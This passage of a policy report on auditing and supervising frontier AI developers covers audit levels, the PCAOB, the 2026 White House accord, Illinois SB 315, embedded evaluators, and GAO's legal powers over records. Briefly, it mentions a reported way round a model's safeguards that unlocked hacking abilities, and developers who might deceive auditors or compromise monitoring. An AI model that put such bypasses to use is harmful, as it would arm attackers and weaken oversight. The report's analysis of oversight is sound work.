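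At AAL-3, the auditor can look into anything and follows major decisions as the company makes them. It looks for large undisclosed training runs using compute accounting, a systematic record of how the developer uses its computing power. Most attempts at concealment should fail, though a company might succeed if it could compromise the monitoring. Someone other than the developer must pay the auditor, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports.

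AAL-4, the highest level, is for readers who assume that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. The auditors check the hardware, take some of it apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control and suggest that it could one day support an agreement between the United States and China. They expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to secret information, so even this plan for private auditing relies on the state at that level.

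They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might be, for example, those that had produced a system less than three months behind the leader within the past year. They don't assign AAL-3 or AAL-4 to any company. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027.

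A developer could thus still deliberately deceive its auditor at either recommended level. Statutory access would help an SAI ask for more than a contract offers, but the SAI would face the same technical gaps at AAL-3 and AAL-4. For example, a legal right to every log would not let it confirm that the logs are complete.

### A board to police the auditors

The US model for overseeing private auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere. A firm must register with the board before it may audit a company listed in the United States. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits and review the auditors' working papers. The board can fine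 a firm, bar individuals from audit work, or revoke the firm's registration.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its budget and rules. The board does not audit companies itself, and each listed company still hires and pays its own auditor.

The PCAOB's political position is weaker than its legal powers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision. The board also had to negotiate for years before it could inspect audit firms in China.

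Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who fell short. The government would have final approval of its standards. As a non-profit, it could pay its staff more than a government department could. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the results. To prevent capture, many of the board's members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could share the power to appoint and remove them.

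*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) makes a related proposal for a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods as AI changes. It argues that publishing standards without a permanent body to maintain them could do harm, because inconsistent standards would multiply and go unheeded. Brundage and colleagues are also concerned about speed, since traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities can change within months.

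Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence and other conflicts of interest. The wider field is still immature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that over half the documents it covered did not specify a role for an auditor, and that more than 66 per cent of the audits were concepts or proposals. It concluded that such audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits.

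### The White House accord

In December 2026 the United States had a voluntary promise of audits, a state law that had not taken effect, and several agreements between developers and evaluators, but no equivalent of the PCAOB for AI.

The promise is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control:

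1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed the dates listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

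Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, though Trump called it morally binding.

The companies are also supposed to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor could start work before knowing what standards the controls must meet. Because the companies set these standards themselves, a favourable report might show only that a developer had met an easy target. The auditor's task is unclear too. Under the accord, the auditor is to assess whether controls work, but according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets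 deadline for external auditor*, companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety".

Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms, but the gap is real, because a developer could hire the consultants who designed its controls to assess them.

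### Illinois from 2028

In July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires audits of large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Californian and New York laws on which Illinois drew have no such requirement. The duty applies from 1 January 2028 to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

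Each of these developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework must address, including cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. Every year the developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the law's section on frameworks. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer complied and include recommendations, as DLA Piper (2026) explains.

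The law therefore gives the auditor criteria, but the developer writes much of their content. An auditor could confirm that a developer's framework covers every required topic even if the developer has set lax risk thresholds. Brundage and colleagues see the same weakness in existing AI rules generally, which mostly require companies to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its quality.

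According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Frontier AI auditors do not yet have a settled set of standards, as accountants do, so the requirement leaves much to the auditor's judgement until someone writes one. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor attest that such a summary is fair.

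Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins report that the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An AAL-2 audit would cost about as much as the maximum first fine. A company with revenue above $500 million could easily afford either, since $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. A developer with something to hide might therefore choose to pay the fine rather than be audited.

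### Evaluators inside the companies

The deepest access that outsiders had by late 2026 came from contracts. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared these staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

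OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These agreements support the claim that private evaluators can move quickly. They began without a statute, and METR's access at Anthropic appears to go well beyond what AAL-1 requires. But the comparison with bank examiners is generous, because a bank, unlike these developers, cannot decide whether to admit its examiners.

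Redaction matters even where the developer has no veto. When METR assessed in November 2026 how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern may well be justified, but readers have to trust METR's account of evidence that the audited company removed. Under the Lima Declaration, by contrast, an SAI itself weighs secrecy against disclosure when it reports.

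### When the developer chooses and pays

The main objection to private auditing is that auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the failures at Enron and at Wirecard, a German payments company, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. An AI evaluator also depends on the developer for access, so even one that takes no money may lose access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report.

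Legal rules on auditor independence help only if they are strict enough. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that New York City's law on bias audits of automated hiring tools gives auditors a reason to meet the minimum requirements for independence and no more, even if the minimum is too low to protect the quality of their work. This risks "audit-washing", in which an audit distracts from, or even excuses, the harm it was supposed to prevent.

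Many of the remedies Brundage and colleagues suggest come from financial auditing. Fees should not depend on the result, lead auditors should own no shares in the developer, and staff should wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. These rules limit obvious conflicts, but the auditor still knows that the developer will decide who gets next year's contract.

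A cap on income from any one client is harder to apply. In other fields, the threshold for concern is typically 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories of the White House accord, and charged them equally, would earn about 17 per cent of its fees from each. It would need other clients or a looser cap, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold.

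The more thorough remedy is for someone other than the audited developer to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk sectors, and a levy on the industry as possible sources of money. Insurers have a direct interest in accurate results because they pay for some of the harm. But some have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for ordinary operational losses than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They don't recommend any one payment model because there is little evidence beyond a few studies, the best known being a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

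In January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year towards other ways of paying auditors. Under both the accord and SB 315, the developer hires its own auditor. If the developer also pays the auditor, the audit could not qualify as AAL-3, no matter how much the auditor saw.

A regulator-run fund would come closest to removing the conflict of interest, provided that the regulator also assigned the auditors. Developers could then neither reward a lenient auditor nor drop a strict one. But the regulator would need staff who could judge which auditors were competent, and a law requiring developers to admit the auditors it sent. The scheme would be much like an SAI that hires outside specialists, except that the private auditor would sign the report.

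## The case for a supervisor with power to intervene

An auditor cannot order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, and its report may come too late to help. If a thief copies a model's weights, or an attacker uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, even a good report a year later cannot undo the harm. Advocates of supervision conclude that a public authority should watch AI developers continuously and have the power to act on what it learns.

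The Lima Declaration, the founding text of public audit, partly supports the case for power to intervene. Section 1 describes audit as part of a regulatory system that should expose breaches early enough for someone to correct them. Under section 11, an SAI whose findings are not binding can take them to the authority responsible for acting. INTOSAI assumed that such an authority exists, as it normally does when a ministry breaks budget rules. Congress has not created one for frontier AI, so a US auditor that found a dangerous fault would know of no federal body with clear legal power to order a repair.

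### A ban with a condition attached

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written by Wills and published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes to create that authority through a conditional ban. A law would prohibit certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. A developer that refused to admit supervisors would lose the right to train its next model. Supervisors' access would therefore not depend on public money, as an SAI's usually does, or on a contract, as METR's does at Anthropic.

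Supervisors would receive regular reports on a developer's activities, safeguards and test results. If something worried them, they could read internal documents, interview staff at any level and sit in on meetings. They could then choose whether to offer informal advice, require changes, delay a launch or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

Suppose a report shows that an unreleased model can carry out most of a simulated cyberattack unaided. The supervisor could ask for the raw results, question the team that ran the test and attend the meeting where the developer decides on release. If the developer had no convincing answer, the supervisor could hold the model back.

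Wills thinks supervision suits fields in which companies know more than the state, such as aviation safety, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection. A regulator has to know what to forbid before it can write a detailed rule, whereas a supervisor can start with less knowledge and change its demands as it learns from the companies' files. At first it might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to the others. Companies also have a reason to be open, since a supervisor that trusts them can leave them alone more often.

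Supervision would also cover models the public never sees. Developers use their newest models internally, including for AI research, and an audit timed to product releases could miss this use entirely. A supervisor could ask about it at any time.

The same discretion creates most of the problems Wills acknowledges. Supervisors might treat two companies differently without good reason, block useful products, or leave developers unsure how to comply. They might defer too much to companies that could later hire them at much higher salaries. Their files would attract hackers. Some advocates of licensing want Congress to exempt a regulator of AI models from parts of ordinary administrative procedure so it could keep pace with the technology, but this would also remove some protection against arbitrary decisions.

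### Bank examiners and resident inspectors

Banking and nuclear power provide most of the practical evidence for continuous supervision. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At the same rate, six AI developers would need 90 to 120 staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and gives its resident inspectors offices at the power plants. Both industries have few enough sites or companies to make this affordable. The United States, for example, has 54 nuclear power plants. In finance, the supervised firms usually pay for supervision through fees.

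Bank supervisors can demand almost any company document, question staff and attend internal meetings. Finance workers are not allowed to use personal email or messaging services for business, so that supervisors can obtain their communications. Supervisors spend most of their time on the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that large banks send in. They also meet managers regularly and occasionally examine one subject in depth. The Federal Reserve mainly judges whether a bank manages its risks well and leaves the bank responsible for the risks themselves.

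An AI supervisor working in this way would start with the developer's own risk reviews. It might then read the reasoning a model writes out while working on a task, test a version of the model without its usual refusals, or repeat a safety test that gave a surprising result. It would probably not need a permanent desk at the company. Britain's bank supervisors tend to work from their own offices, although the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency tends to post staff permanently at banks. White-box testing would be better done on the developer's premises, to avoid making another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

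The argument for constant attention to banks and nuclear plants is that serious problems can arise at any time. Banks can collapse within days, and nuclear accidents have happened during routine operation. AI developers may change even faster. Between annual audits like those Illinois will require, a developer could train an internal model, use it for months and replace it.

Close contact makes capture more likely. Supervisors may hope for a job at the company or come to share its outlook, and the confidentiality that encourages companies to talk also hides lenient treatment from the public. To reduce this risk, regulators can move supervisors to a different institution at least every five years and make them wait several years before joining a company they supervised. They can also examine the same issue at several companies at once and have another body review the supervisors' work. However,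 when supervisors rotate, the regulator loses some of the detailed knowledge that a dedicated team builds up. Five years is also a long time in AI, where a developer may replace its leading model many times before a supervisor moves on.

This evidence shows that continuous supervision is feasible, but a regime can survive for political reasons whether or not it works. Banking and nuclear power also have accepted measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core, while AI has no equivalent. Advocates reasonably argue that this favors flexible supervisors over fixed rules, but the lack of agreed measures would also make it harder for a supervisor to justify stopping a model and easier to put off a decision.

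### Pre-release access in the United States

The nearest American practice began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order called for a classified process to measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to select those partners. The order disclaimed any authority to create compulsory licensing or preclearance.

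Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, reported that an earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days for the review, and that the order moved the review from the civilian centre now called CAISSI to the national security agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

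On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government took a much stronger measure. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even a foreign employee working in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a US company had raised concerns with senior officials about a way round the safeguards that could give users access to the models' full hacking abilities.

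Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the danger. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It also complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic still wanted government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

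On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It received approval for a broad launch in early July. By then Anthropic's models had returned, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

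The legal basis was weak. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreign person. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone using Fable sees its answers but not its weights or source code, and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

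In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Conner is a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the Trump administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The administration completed its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders were unsure which models it covered.

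The episode partly supports Wills's argument, because the government took two models out of use within hours, which no auditor could have done. But officials acted without the statute, defined powers and gradual steps that Wills proposes, and outsiders could not tell what standard the models had failed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could secretly favour a political ally or a company he had invested in. It would still let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model if Congress required disclosure and the courts could review the decision.

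### Why an auditor should not approve models

Giving an independent public auditor the power to approve models would run into the Lima Declaration's objection that pre-audit blurs responsibility. INTOSAI applied the same caution to advice in section 12, which allows an SAI to give parliament and the administration expert opinions as long as they do not anticipate its later audit findings.

The Fable case shows how quickly responsibility can become unclear, even without formal approval. Before the launch, the US government tested the model's safeguards with Anthropic and others. When Commerce objected to those safeguards in June, Anthropic cited the earlier tests in its defence. An auditor that had taken part in those tests would have struggled to judge impartially who was right.

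A supervisor has the same conflict, though a weaker one if, like the Federal Reserve, it leaves responsibility with the company. If it lets a model go ahead and the model then causes harm, it has a reason to play down the warnings it received. This is a reason to put the auditor outside the supervisor, but it doesn't show that an auditor can manage without a supervisor.

### GAO and the failed banks

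US banking has both an auditor and a supervisor, and two bank failures in March 2023 show how they work together. Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198 per cent between 2019 and 2021, and Signature Bank's by 134 per cent, compared with a median of 33 per cent at 19 comparable banks. Both relied heavily on uninsured deposits, which customers tend to withdraw quickly in a crisis. The failures may cost the federal deposit insurance fund $22.5 billion.

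GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), which drew on supervisory records and staff interviews, found that the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had identified numerous concerns at both banks, some as early as 2018, and had generally followed their own rules for telling the banks about them. The banks were slow to respond, and the regulators did not move to stronger measures in time. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco began enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 but had not completed it when the bank failed. The FDIC did not substantially downgrade Signature until the day before its collapse.

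GAO traced part of the delay to the Federal Reserve's procedures, which often gave examiners no measurable criteria for recommending enforcement. The FDIC's New York office could not fill the team dedicated to Signature and carried out some reviews late or not at all, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. In a later audit, GAO found that the FDIC had no formal process to ensure that it consulted the examiners of large banks before deciding whether to escalate a concern.

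The law already requires bank supervisors to take increasingly severe measures as a bank's capital falls. But capital can be among the last things to deteriorate, so GAO wanted Congress to add earlier triggers, such as poor management or exposure to rising interest rates. In 2011, twelve years before the two banks failed, GAO had recommended that regulators consider such triggers. So an auditor's report on one disaster can come well before the next.

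Even so, Congress had not acted on the triggers by February 2026, and in August the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures.

The bank regulators' record suggests that powers alone would not be enough for an AI supervisor. The regulators had access, dedicated teams and the authority to intervene, yet they left known problems uncorrected for years. A law on AI supervision could set triggers for intervention from the start, for instance by requiring the supervisor to act if a developer left a serious flaw in its safeguards unrepaired for a fixed number of days. An SAI could then check whether the supervisor had acted when it should have.

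A strong supervisor would also make the SAI's job easier. If supervisors could demand test logs, internal reviews and records of release decisions, their files would contain much of the evidence an auditor needs. GAO can already audit public agencies, so it could examine those files without a new power over private companies. It could start with the 2026 controls and ask what evidence Commerce had on 12 June, and what had changed by the time Commerce withdrew them. The classified parts of the process would limit what GAO could publish.

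## Can a national law open a developer's records?

In the United States, a national law could probably open a developer's records. Congress can investigate private companies and can delegate part of that power to GAO, which already has a procedure for taking a company to court if it refuses to produce records. But no statute entitles GAO to AI developers' training and safety records. Britain's Parliament could pass such a law with fewer constitutional obstacles. The European Union already has a law of this kind, but it gives the power to a regulator rather than an auditor.

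### How GAO enforces a right to records

Section 716 of title 31 of the US Code, *Availability of information and inspection of records*, sets out the procedure, which differs for government agencies and private companies.

A federal agency must give the Comptroller General whatever information GAO requires about the agency's duties, powers, activities, organisation and finances. If a record does not arrive within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General may write to the agency head, stating GAO's authority and reason for inspecting it. The agency head has 20 days to respond and must describe any record the agency is withholding and explain why. If GAO still cannot inspect the record, the Comptroller General may report the refusal to the President, the White House budget director, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress. After 20 more days, GAO may sue in the federal district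 court in Washington. An agency that then disobeys a court order risks punishment for contempt.

Subsection (c) covers everyone outside the federal government and has no waiting periods. The Comptroller General may subpoena a record that a company has not made available, but only if GAO already has access to it "by law or by agreement". The subpoena must identify the record and GAO's authority to inspect it, and GAO can serve it by registered mail. If the company refuses, GAO may sue in any federal district where the company is located or does business. The court can order the company to produce the record and punish disobedience as contempt.

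So subsection (c) only lets GAO enforce a right of access that it already has under another law or an agreement. GAO could not use it to demand the logs of OpenAI's latest training run without such a right to those logs.

### A one-clause statute

If Congress passed a single clause giving GAO access, on request, to any record a frontier developer holds about the training, testing or safeguards of its models, section 716 would supply the other legal provisions needed.

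GAO might start with a developer's published claim that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. GAO asks for the test logs, and the developer sends a two-page summary. GAO then issues a subpoena that lists the logs and cites the new clause. The developer still refuses, so GAO sues in San Francisco, where the developer has its offices.

In the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1984), an appeal over a GAO subpoena to an aircraft maker, the court asked whether GAO had lawful authority and a lawful purpose, whether the records were relevant to that purpose, and whether the demand was unreasonable. Under this test, the judge would not have to decide whether the safety claim was true. The new clause would supply the authority. GAO could describe its purpose as informing Congress about the reliability of safety claims,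 and the logs would plainly be relevant. A developer might do better by arguing that a demand was too broad, for instance if GAO asked for every log from a three-month run. Courts also refuse to enforce subpoenas issued for an improper purpose such as harassment, as *United States v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* notes.

McDonnell Douglas also argued that suing to enforce the law is a job for the executive branch, so an officer of Congress could not do it. The court disagreed because GAO was using the subpoena to gather information for Congress, not to accuse the company of breaking the law. An AI auditor that stuck to gathering information could rely on the same reasoning.

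Subsection (d) would still let the executive branch block some requests. GAO may not issue a subpoena or sue if the record relates to activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. This could matter a great deal for AI because the June 2026 executive order put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models qualify for pre-release review. If the President designated that review as an intelligence activity, GAO could lose access to the developer's own records of it. GAO also cannot compel a record that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to it.

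The remaining exception applies if the President or the budget director certifies that freedom-of-information law would allow the government to withhold the record, as an internal deliberation or a law-enforcement file, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. The deadline for issuing the certificate runs from GAO's report on an agency's refusal. The procedure for companies includes no such report, so it is hard to see how a certificate could stop a subpoena to a developer.

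A single clause would leave other gaps. Subsection (c) covers only records, so GAO could not use it to compel an interview with an engineer or to run tests on a model. A developer might argue that a model's weights are not a record. GAO also could not obtain logs that the developer never kept. Congress would need to define the records, require developers to keep them for a fixed period, and provide separately for interviews and testing.

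### The cost of going to court

GAO first asked McDonnell Douglas for the disputed documents in September 1978. It suspected the company of knowingly overstating its costs on an Air Force contract worth more than $80 million, which earned a profit of 42 per cent instead of the planned 18. Congress gave GAO its general subpoena power in 1980, and GAO served a subpoena in March 1981. A court dismissed the first enforcement case, so GAO issued a second subpoena in January 1982 and won in court in July 1983. The judge suspended the order until the appeal was over, and the appeal court did not rule until December 1984, more than six years after GAO's first request.

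A frontier developer could release and retire several models in that time. Even if a court eventually ordered it to hand over the logs, the findings might describe a model that nobody used any more. Staats told Congress in 1978 that court enforcement could delay GAO's reports on oil, and that GAO therefore encouraged companies to cooperate voluntarily.

Congress could set short deadlines for hearings, require developers to produce records while an appeal continued, and impose financial penalties for delay. Under the 1975 energy law, the penalty for disobeying certain GAO orders is up to $10,000 a day, according to the US Code. Refusing one order for a year would cost at most $3.65 million, less than 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. An AI law would need much larger penalties, and someone other than GAO should impose them. The energy law lets the Comptroller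 General assess the penalty, but the Supreme Court has since held, in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), that Congress cannot give executive functions to an officer it can remove.

### GAO against the Vice President

GAO's position is weaker when it sues the government. In 2001 two members of Congress asked it to investigate an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, after reports that selected outsiders had attended its meetings. GAO asked who had attended, how the task force had chosen them and what the work had cost. Cheney refused, and in February 2002 GAO sued under section 716, the first time it had taken the executive branch to court for information.

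The court dismissed the case that December without deciding whether GAO had a right to the records. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* explains that the Comptroller General lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury. He had suffered none personally. He was acting for Congress, and the court considered Congress's injury too vague, partly because no chamber or committee had subpoenaed the information. GAO thought the ruling was wrong but chose not to spend several years on an appeal.

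In January 2017 Congress tried to strengthen GAO's access to records with the *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017*, which the Senate passed by 99 votes to none, according to LegiScan. Section 716 now expressly authorises GAO to sue for agency records and directs courts to recognise that authority until Congress repeals it. This addresses the court's objection in the Cheney case that Congress had not clearly authorised the suit. It does not settle whether GAO has suffered the injury needed for standing, a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot simply waive.

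The ruling probably has little bearing on suits against companies. The court applied an especially strict test because the case was a dispute between two branches of government, and the Congressional Research Service saw little reason to think the ruling had weakened GAO's access to private records. The 2017 amendment covers only agency records.

For AI, this means the route that needs no new law is the less certain one in court. GAO can already ask the Commerce Department for its files on frontier models, including those of its model-testing centre, but it may not be able to force the department to hand them over. GAO would have more leverage if a congressional committee also subpoenaed the same files, since the court in the Cheney case stressed the lack of a subpoena. The executive branch can also use its certificate to block a lawsuit. In 2000 GAO asked the State Department, the Defense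 Department and the National Security Council how the government approved UN peacekeeping operations. It reached agreements with the two departments, but the budget director certified the council's records, so GAO could not sue for them.

### What government contracts already open

GAO can also get access through an agreement, even one it is not a party to. In the McDonnell Douglas case, GAO relied on a clause in the company's Air Force contract that let the Comptroller General examine "directly pertinent" records for three years after the final payment. Federal law requires a similar clause in many federal contracts.

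The word "directly" severely limits GAO's access to contractors' records. In 1973 the drug company Merck agreed to sell medicines to two federal agencies at fixed prices. GAO demanded the company's cost records the next year, while senators were pressing it to look into drug companies' profits. Merck sued, and the Supreme Court settled the dispute almost nine years later in *Bowsher v. Merck & Co., Inc* (1983). The Court allowed GAO to inspect records of direct costs, such as materials, labour and manufacturing overheads. It denied GAO access to records of research and development, marketing, distribution and administration costs, except where those costs formed part of the direct costs. A congressman had added the word "directly" in 1951 to stop GAO from "snooping" in contractors' books, and the Court interpreted the word in line with that purpose.

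AI companies sell to the US government in much the same way as Merck did. In 2025 the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the General Services Administration arranged for agencies to use chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic for $1. Where an agreement has the usual access clause, GAO could probably see the records of work done specially for the government, such as tests of a version adapted for military staff. But a developer trains its general-purpose model for all its customers, so the training cost looks like the research and development costs that the Court barred GAO from examining. A $1 price also leaves very little to audit. GAO would have a stronger claim to records under a contract whose price depends on the developer's costs, because the limits in the Merck case applied to fixed-price contracts. Few of these agreements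 are public in full, so some may contain wider access rights.

Congress could write a wider clause. Merck did not dispute that Congress could require every contractor to open all its cost records, however remote from the contract, as a condition of doing business with the government. A future AI contract could therefore require access to training logs and safety tests. This would be a modest reform, but it would not cover developers that don't sell to the government, and a developer that disliked the terms could give up its government business.

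### The firms rescued in 2008

Congress gave GAO much broader access during the financial crisis. In October 2008 it created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which spent public money on rescuing banks and other companies. A May 2009 amendment gave GAO access, on request, to almost any material belonging to or used by companies in the programme, including electronic communications. Under the US Code's *Oversight and audits*, GAO could also approach a company's directors, employees, outside accountants and financial advisers.

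Three features of this law would be useful for AI. Every agreement between the Treasury and a participating company had to provide for GAO's access, so a company knew the terms before it took the money. GAO could not publish trade secrets, but it could give them to the congressional committees with jurisdiction. The Treasury paid the full cost of GAO's oversight, so GAO did not have to take staff away from other audits.

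But GAO had these powers only to review the programme's performance, and they were due to end once the government had disposed of its last asset and its last insurance contract had expired. Other access laws are also tied to public programmes. GAO may subpoena "any person" for an audit of a programme under the Social Security Act, according to the Social Security Administration's *Issuance of Subpenas by Comptroller General*. Under the coronavirus relief law, it may see the records of contractors and aid recipients, according to the US Code. Neither law would help with a developer that trains its models with private money. The 1975 energy law remains the best precedent for opening such a developer's records.

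### Does the Constitution require public money?

Audit is traditionally tied to public money, but nothing in the US Constitution appears to require this. The Supreme Court has said that Congress's power to investigate reaches as far as its potential power to legislate and spend. According to the Congressional Research Service, this lets Congress compel information from private persons and organisations as well as agencies, unless they have a constitutional privilege. Congress can regulate the sale of AI models across state lines, so it can investigate how companies make them. It may also delegate investigation. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court took several powers away from the Federal Election Commission but let it keep its investigative powers, because Congress could have given those to one of its own committees.

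Legal limits apply to how an auditor gets a company's information and what happens to it afterwards. The company can object to unreasonable searches, the loss of its trade secrets and compelled speech. It cannot withhold records just because they would incriminate it, since the privilege against self-incrimination belongs to individuals.

### Subpoenas, warrants and surprise visits

The Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a small plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favor. But the Court made the warrant easy to get. The inspector could get one by showing that the agency had selected the firm under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence that the firm had broken a rule.

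The Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect frequent inspection. *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard, set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit their time, place and scope closely enough to take the place of a warrant.

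AI developers would probably not qualify as a closely regulated industry. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard. It refused to add hotels, although cities had licensed them for generations. Frontier AI has been regulated for far less time. A statute could try to create a closely regulated industry by imposing detailed rules on developers, but a court might reasonably suspect that the rules existed to avoid warrants.

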